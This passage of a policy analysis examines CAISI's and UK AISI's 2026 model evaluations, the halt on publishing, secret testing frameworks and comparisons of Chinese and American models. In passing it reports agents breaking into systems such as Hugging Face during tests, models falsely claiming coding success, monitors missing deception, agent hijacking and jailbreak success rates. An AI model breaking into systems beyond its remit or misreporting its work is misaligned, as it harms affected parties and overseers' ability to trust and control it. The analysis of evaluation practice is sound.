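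The institute gave less attention to OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It said in August that it would investigate further with both companies. Its October paper includes Sol in the simulations but concentrates on Mythos 5's attack, and does not analyse Sol's two July actions in the same way. That is a reasonable priority because Mythos 5's actions were much worse, but it leaves the public knowing less about why Sol acted as it did.

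### The outside review

In August the institute said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out its scope. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that the institute was giving METR the records and relevant access. They did not say what the review would cover or when it would finish, and METR had published nothing from it by late November.

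Anthropic gave more detail about a separate METR investigation into Anthropic's own incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with the investigators.

The institute's review matters because both parties that have investigated so far have an interest in where the blame falls. The institute looks better if the model is to blame, and Anthropic looks better if the set-up is. The October paper deliberately focuses on the model, and it notes that alignment is only one part of preventing such accidents.

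If METR examines only the agents' records, it will cover much the same ground. To check the institute's account of its own conduct, METR would also need to ask staff why nobody had reconsidered the open internet access, and to see the results of the audit of past evaluations. It would also need to be free to publish its findings without the institute's approval.

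## How has politics changed what the US centre tests and publishes?

UK AISI published an unflattering report on its own accident within a week and named the models involved. CAISI, by contrast, appears to have published no assessment devoted to an American model since December 2024. The White House reportedly told it to stop publishing 18 months after that, so the instruction explains less of the gap than its critics suppose. Politics has more clearly affected who runs the centre, which agencies lead the most sensitive tests and how close the staff are to the White House.

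### Three heads in four months

When Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, he complained that people had for too long used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He promised that CAISI would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial AI secure. According to Axios, the centre was expected to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration. It kept testing models, however, and five months after the renaming it published its study of cheating, which reflected badly on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

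The new politics showed more in how the Commerce Department presented results. When CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still have been sound, but after celebrating this result in those terms, Lutnick is unlikely to welcome one that favours a Chinese model.

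Anonymous sources are the basis for the account of Collin Burns's removal after four days in April 2026. The Washington Post attributed the removal to a past job at Anthropic, which is plausible because the administration was already fighting the company. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the labelling was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critique by the Brennan Center, a legal research group.

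The centre has also employed people from OpenAI, so if the Post's account is right, the objection was to one company that the administration was quarrelling with.

Chris Fall, who took over as head of the centre, said in May that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding advanced AI. He had resigned by 21 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall left about six weeks after the reported instruction to stop publishing, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected.

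This turnover matters more at CAISI than it would at an agency with a firm legal basis. Transformer points out that no law defines the centre's current responsibilities, including its agreements with developers and its tests of foreign models. A president can therefore reassign them without asking Congress, and a director who objects has no statute to rely on.

Deleting old posts would be a more direct form of interference, but there is little evidence of it. The announcement of the May 2026 testing agreements was missing from NIST's list of CAISI publications on 4 June, a month after it came out, and again in late November. Someone may have removed it, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits CAISI's evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has its own page on the website. The list still includes two joint British and American tests of American models from the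 Biden years, which an administration trying to erase its predecessor's work would probably have removed.

### The order that moved cyber testing elsewhere

The bigger change began with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software flaws alarmed officials in spring 2026. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office for cyber policy, was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the next day, so two parts of the government were apparently preparing to test the same companies' models.

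On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the security agencies the leading role in cyber tests. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives responsibility to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the country's electronic intelligence service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models exceed it.

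The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, with rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure
- help the government choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

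The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models. It does not name CAISI. The three agencies need only consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, along with several White House officials.

The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so they don't address whether a model deceives its users. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and a coding assistant that lies about its work is neither. The order provides for sharing the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Nothing in it requires CAISI to stop testing or publishing, so if CAISI had to stop publishing, somebody made that decision separately.

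It is also doubtful whether the new arrangement produces better tests. The Brennan Center notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and that the NSA's leadership went through a political purge in 2025. It adds that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside technical expert can catch a mistake.

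Industry-friendly advisers seem to have shaped the order too. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade the president to hold off, and that he dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

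### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after the executive order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies during the pause, which would apply while the government carried out the order.

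The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is the only security reason that has emerged, and it comes from the newspaper, not from a public statement by Cairncross.

Rivalry between agencies could also have contributed. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and for the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose department now helps run the new tests. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI's public reports would have been an awkward alternative to the new group's secret ones. Pressure from industry is less likely, at least from OpenAI, which had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before.

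The White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. That reply doesn't address whether the centre may publish.

In response to the report, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. His office made the letter public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose its new role. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build on their work.

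Budd's letter is slightly wrong about who decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. It says the order gives that decision to the NSA's director. Under the order, the director decides which models pass the threshold, but the agencies that run the process decide on sharing. This helps anyone arguing for publication, because the Treasury and CISA also have a say in sharing.

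Members of Congress were still asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. In November, the White House did not answer an ABC News reporter's specific questions about the centre. The evidence for the halt is therefore one newspaper's sources, a senator who acted on their account, and the fact that the White House has not denied it despite several chances to do so. That makes the halt very likely, but its exact terms remain unknown.

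### How many of the 40 evaluations were ever public?

Critics of the halt sometimes exaggerate what it ended. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says that CAISI had built "a public track record of more than forty evaluations". The number comes from CAISI's May 2026 announcement, which counted tests the centre had completed rather than published, as the Miami Herald correctly reported at the time. Some of those tests were on models that were still unreleased, so they could hardly have been public.

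NIST's website shows eight reports on particular models, including two that the American centre wrote with UK AISI before its 2025 renaming.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | Anthropic, US |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China |
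| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
| *Reported halt, June 2026* | | |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI, China |
| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China |

Five of the eight reports came out before CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. If each report counts as one evaluation, the public had seen at most about one in eight. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the DeepSeek report covered several models and NIST does not explain what it counts as an evaluation. It could also be lower if the total leaves out tests from before the renaming. Either way, CAISI kept most of its evaluations private before anyone told it to.

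The table also shows how narrow the halt has been in practice. The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, according to NIST, less than six weeks after the Journal's story. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed within days of that model's launch. Both reports cover hacking ability, the subject that supposedly made publication dangerous. ABC News's statement in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too sweeping.

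NIST's list includes no assessment of an American model between the halt and 24 November. The reports on Chinese models use American ones only for comparison. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the Chinese model's cyber capabilities are similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

This pattern has three possible explanations. The pause may have ended quietly in July, and CAISI may since have chosen to write only about Chinese models. The instruction may have applied only to American models from the start. Or officials may be approving reports one by one. The public evidence doesn't show which is right, but in each case an American customer gets nothing from CAISI about the product they use.

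The centre was already in that position before the halt. Its last assessment of an American model dates from December 2024, the month before Trump took office. Two later publications come close to being such assessments. The September 2025 note on flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products mostly referred readers to the companies' own accounts, and the cheating study named American models but did not assess any of them in full. The long gap before the halt suggests that the change of administration, or the terms of the centre's agreements, matters more than the June 2026 instruction.

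The effect on work about misaligned behaviour is also hard to measure, because CAISI published only one such study in the year between its renaming and the halt. Finding none in the five and a half months afterwards would not be surprising even if nobody had interfered. CAISI's response to the accidents of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, is a better test. The affected company and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within weeks, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), the sworn statement in Protect Democracy's lawsuit. NIST's list contains no CAISI account of those events.

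Under its new name, the centre has published a guide to preparing for and responding to incidents while training and evaluating AI. NIST as a whole also continues to measure models. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that the agency had launched a programme to grade models' performance in selected areas using exclusive data. But the guide is advice to testers and the programme grades performance, so neither shows whether a particular model misleads its users.

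CAISI's private results may still reach some buyers. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, to help evaluate AI before agencies buy it. A federal purchasing officer could therefore learn from CAISI about a fault that a programmer paying for the same model would not hear about.

### A framework that only companies can read

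The executive order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Two days later, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quoted a White House official as saying that the voluntary framework was "complete by the deadline", and reported that the White House would not say when companies would start using it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters story, describes the tests as measuring hacking ability and reports that the official gave no details of the measurements or of how the government would report results.

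The White House planned to keep its framework for testing AI models secret. On 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said that only participating companies would get the details. That would exclude researchers, American allies and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported on the reaction the same day in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants and says that, judging by leaks, the framework doesn't seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

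Keeping the framework secret does little to stop companies from preparing for the test, the usual reason for hiding one, because the companies being tested are the ones who can read it. Secrecy does keep it from foreign governments, which might learn from it what American agencies fear most. But El-Mallawany writes that the White House reportedly acknowledged that the framework is not classified, so officials apparently did not consider the document itself a national security secret. They could presumably publish its procedures and leave out the threshold.

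Cairncross's office told Protect Democracy on 17 August that its request for records would take more than 20 days because of "limited resources", and the group appealed the next day. On 1 September, as part of its lawsuit, the group asked a federal court in Washington for an urgent order. It wanted Congress to see the records before deciding whether to renew a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which was due to lapse at the end of the month. Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, appeared to depend on that law.

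The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October Cairncross's office wrote to the group declining to produce key documents about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* in The Information, which obtained the letter. The letter is much firmer evidence than the June reports about CAISI because it is a written decision by the office itself. It also makes those reports easier to believe, since the Journal's earlier story named Cairncross, whose office later refused the records.

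If a developer announces next year that its model has been through the government's review, users and others outside the process won't know what the model had to do to pass, because of the secrecy.

### Closer to the White House

A change in who the centre reports to could matter more than its second renaming, to CAISSI, which looks cosmetic. Reuters reported in October that officials from the centre would move to the White House. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

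ABC News describes the worry that findings could be altered or softened to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Officials who read the results early can act on them faster, but they can also withhold them from everyone else.

When a law or published order requires an agency to report to the White House, outsiders know who can see a draft and can ask what changed. An informal request doesn't give them that information, so in this respect an informal arrangement is worse for credibility than a formal one. No evidence has emerged that anyone at the White House has altered a finding, but under this arrangement outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it if someone had.

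In September, Trump called for "tremendous self-policing" by developers under a voluntary pact, which now includes a pledge to hire outside auditors. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

### Does the security argument cover deception?

The government has a good case for keeping some cyber findings secret. Attackers can follow a detailed report on how a model breaks into a network the day it is published, while the owners of vulnerable systems may need weeks or longer to protect themselves. Even a ranking has some value to criminals, who can use it to choose which model to try first.

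These are reasons to withhold details, but CAISI's own behaviour shows that they don't rule out a summary. After the halt, it published results on the hacking ability of three Chinese models, at least two of them open-weight. NIST warns that users who run open-weight models themselves can get round the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model or ban an attacker. A closed American model is safer to write about in this respect because its maker can fix a flaw before the report comes out. The best defence of the current pattern is that American models are more capable, so details of what they can do are more dangerous. That is a reason to take more care with them, but it doesn't explain why the public gets no summary at all.

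Britain's AI Security Institute publishes such summaries. It gives average success rates on 70 of its cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and reports that GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. These results show how capable the American models are without explaining how to carry out an attack.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for misaligned behaviour. Suppose CAISI gave a released model 500 coding tasks and found that it claimed success on 20 of them when the code still failed. A summary could include the model version, the kind of task, the number of runs, the 4% rate and whether the model had its normal safeguards, without giving an attacker anything to use. CAISI published this kind of result about o4-mini in 2025, and there is no sign that it did any harm.

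ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. This is quite a good comparison for tests of whether a model gives its owner false reports. It is a poor one for hacking tests because publishing their results could help attackers, whereas a crash report doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

Some harder cases fall in between. A study might find a phrase that makes a model ignore its instructions, which an attacker could use to hijack it. Another might show which kinds of deception a company's monitors fail to catch. In either case, CAISI could publish the failure rate at once and withhold the phrase or the weakness until the developer has dealt with it.

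Readers of a summary have to take the government's word for it. Jake Taylor, whom El-Mallawany describes as CAISI's founding director, proposed in August that the federal government address this by providing public, standardised testing tools. He argued that having trusted and independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosing them. For hacking tests, this goes too far if it means releasing the most dangerous tasks. The Federation of American Scientists has a better proposal for those tests, which is to have government-funded research centres that already hold the necessary security clearances check the classified assessments. These centres don't depend on developers' money, so they could catch errors without making the details public.

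Taylor's proposal is reasonable as it stands for testing deception. A public set of coding tasks would let any customer repeat the government's test on the model they use, and NIST could keep a second, private set to catch developers who had trained on the public one.

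## Are the US reports on Chinese models fair?

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are the best available check on its neutrality. Its political superiors want American AI to win, but the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Outsiders with enough computing power can therefore repeat the public parts of the tests, and would have a good chance of noticing if CAISI had distorted its results.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

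President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, and the first came out on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

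- The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. On software and hacking tasks it solved over 20% more.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. This attack is called agent hijacking.
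- R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past refusals. The American models responded to 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered one Chinese company's models, so they can't show that about foreign AI in general. The technical report was more careful. MeriTalk quoted its statement that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and its warning that the measurements had known limitations.

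Darin LaHood, a Republican member of Congress, hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. The hijacking result is relevant to that bill because an agent on an official's laptop might read a malicious email, but the finding on cost is not relevant.

### Which American model is the right comparison?

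"The best U.S. model" is a demanding standard, and a different choice changes the result. CAISI listed these scores (in percent) in its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss (open-weight) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, hacking | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench, hacking | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
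| SWE-Bench Verified, software | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU, knowledge | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA, science | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025, mathematics | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight tests. But gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, lost to V3.1 on six and won only the two hacking tests. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers can't choose GPT-5, so the comparison that matters to it is between gpt-oss and V3.1, which V3.1 mostly won. CAISI published the numbers for that comparison, but not in its headline findings.

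### What counts as cheaper?

The 2025 cost comparison favoured an American model, GPT-5 mini, but the next one favoured a Chinese model. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results across the seven ranging from 53% less to 41% more. The centre included this in its key findings, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were determined to make Chinese models look bad.

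CAISI compares the full cost of completing a task, counting only tasks that both models solve. This is better than comparing list prices, because a model with low prices can still be expensive if it needs far more text to reach an answer. The choice of American model matters more. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on public benchmarks or had significantly higher prices, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest serious rival to V4 Pro.

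UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* instead pairs each Chinese model with an American one of similar hacking ability. On tasks that both always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Buyers who already pay for Opus need this comparison, but those looking for the cheapest adequate model need CAISI's.

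Other estimates are closer to the British result. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites the testing company Artificial Analysis, which found that GLM-5.2 had similar abilities to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost.

### Filters on, filters off

In its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters, to measure capability, and switched them back on to measure resistance to misuse. Each choice is defensible, and the report discloses both. But no customer can buy an American model that has both scores at once, so the comparison makes American products look slightly better than they are.

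The Chinese models had no added filters in either set of tests, because a company that downloads the weights gets none. CAISI ran them on its own servers and did not test the versions that Z.ai and DeepSeek sell online. It warned that those versions might give different results, especially on security. The safeguard scores therefore compare a self-hosted Chinese model with a filtered American service.

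CAISI still reported some good results for GLM-5.2. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and it withstood attacks designed specifically for it longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it never refused in 10 tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. These mixed results would be surprising if CAISI designed its tests to make Chinese models fail.

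### Whose propaganda counts?

CAISI also put its political questions to American models, which a fair comparison requires. For the Kimi K2 Thinking report, it asked Kimi, three other Chinese models and GPT-5 the same questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. Each model's score was the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI published both figures, though the Chinese one alone would have made Kimi look much worse, and it described Kimi as relatively uncensored outside Chinese.

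The test is also lopsided because every talking point comes from the Chinese government. An American model could repeat a false claim from Washington without lowering its score. The results show that Chinese models repeat Beijing's talking points more than American models do, but they don't show which models are more politically slanted overall. MeriTalk pointed out that the 2025 comparison omitted xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language.

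The 2025 announcement also gives the ratio, four times as many narratives, without the underlying rates. Those could be 1% and 4%, or 20% and 80%, which would mean very different things to a user.

Outside testing offers some support for the general direction of CAISI's finding. *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*, by nankezhou, cites an experiment by the testing company Promptfoo in which DeepSeek-R1 censored or refused about 85% of roughly 1,360 sensitive prompts. This doesn't confirm CAISI's figure, because refusing to discuss a subject is different from repeating propaganda about it.

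### How many months behind?

In 2026 CAISI began expressing the gap between American and Chinese models in months. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek reported results level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is

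p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts each model's ability to a scale where 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task, and compares the trends for American and Chinese models. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The result depends heavily on a few tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in science or mathematics. Most of its deficit comes from three others, where it trailed by 14 to 17 percentage points: hacking challenges, abstract puzzles, and PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five fields, so the one hacking test counted as much as three mathematics tests combined. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score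 from only some of the tasks. Another equally reasonable mix of tests could have produced a smaller gap.

CAISI could favour American models by choosing tests they win. In its V4 Pro report, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". Publishing the list beforehand would have been more convincing, but the report does include the tests where V4 Pro did well.

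Private tests also make sense, because developers can't easily prepare a model for a test they have never seen. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes subtle tuning to public benchmarks as standard practice at many AI companies, which often buy training data for the tests they are behind on. Z.ai probably cares about these scores slightly more than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because they directly affect its share price. But nobody outside CAISI can check its PortBench results. The other two tests are less of a problem, since the hacking challenges are public and an outside foundation owns the puzzles.

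### Do other testers find the same gap?

UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months is shorter than CAISI's eight, but it covers only hacking and includes a newer model, GLM-5.2. The two institutes agree much more closely when they assess the same subject.

| Tester | Model | What the tester measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks it chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
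| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Attack on a simulated network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several fields combined | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |

Both institutes found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6. They used different tasks, so their agreement is good evidence that CAISI's measurement was sound. However, the institutes work together and may share some blind spots. For example, UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it didn't tune its set-up to get the best out of them.

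Wider estimates are compatible with both. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese models are 3 to 12 months behind, according to 虎嗅网's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of the think tank's report.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. CAISI also tested whether a model could turn a flaw into a working attack. The choice of test makes a large difference in Z.ai's own figures for its next model, GLM-5.3. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model scored 84.5% on a test of detecting flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which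 tests building attacks, it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

A gap of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability when the best models have just improved sharply. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 as only four months behind in hacking, but it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was announced two months before GLM-5.2. People can therefore play the Chinese threat up or down by choosing whether to quote the months or the scores.

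### The unnamed rivals of Kimi K3

The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the hardest of the 2026 reports to check. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot had released the weights. They labelled it preliminary and ran only some tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

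On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models.

Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the institutes did not name those American models. CAISI did name the models it compared in its report on GLM-5.2, published days earlier. In that report, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on the same benchmark, both with their filters off. Kimi K3 is 44 percentage points behind the unnamed leaders but only 6 to 9 behind these two models, which were on public sale. The runs weren't identical, since GLM-5.2 scored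 three points higher in the joint assessment than in CAISI's report. Still, a reader of the joint assessment alone would think Kimi K3 was much further behind ordinary American products than it was.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may lag in hacking because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. The theory is plausible for Kimi K3, but it is a poor general explanation because CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

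### A rerun in Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute has tested one of CAISI's results. In October 2026, it published its own ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3, reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The benchmark awards up to 16 points per task.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute | 21.0% | 52.1% | 32.6% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% | 38.1% |
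| Z.ai | | 54.4% | |

The scores for GLM-5.2 are almost identical. For GLM-5.3, CAISI published a higher score than the Chinese developer did, partly because it took the best of three attempts at each task while the Japanese testers made one. So CAISI did not understate what the Chinese model could do. A high hacking score can also serve a political purpose by making a foreign model look dangerous, but the other two results show that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. Z.ai thought so too, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the model's security, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

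In the Japanese testers' first run, GLM-5.3 scored 3.8%, far below its predecessor, because it never submitted its work to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings that controlled how the model received its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 52.1%. A tester who wanted a Chinese model to fail could have stopped after the first run and published that score, which was accurate but meaningless.

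CAISI takes precautions against this kind of error. For GLM-5.2, it used the developer's recommended settings, including the one that preserves the model's reasoning, and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Such checks take time. CAISI took 22 days to finish its report on GLM-5.2, but the Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. At that speed, a mistake like the first Japanese one could easily become an official finding. Rerunning a test afterwards is fairly cheap, though. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks would cost about $679 in usage fees.

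### Why only Chinese models?

CAISI's measurements have held up well where others could check them, and several of its findings favour Chinese models. The framing is much less neutral, but it is more nationalist than partisan, since LaHood wanted votes from both parties. Lutnick, however, credited the DeepSeek report to Trump.

The political warnings have also changed less with the evidence than the measurements have. In 2025 Lutnick warned against DeepSeek because it was weak. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Americans were adopting Chinese models because of their low cost and "near-frontier performance". Its report opens by comparing the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which also spread because it was cheap and good enough. Chinese models can be risky for either reason, but a warning that continues after the evidence has changed this much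 probably rests more on distrust of China than on CAISI's tests.

The clearest bias is in whose models CAISI reports on. NIST lists no assessment devoted to an American model since 2024, while AISI has published separate evaluations of GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. The AI Action Plan explains part of the difference, and CAISI's agreements with American developers may explain more of it. Neither justifies the lack of a report on OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI has already tested as a comparison and could report on without OpenAI's permission.

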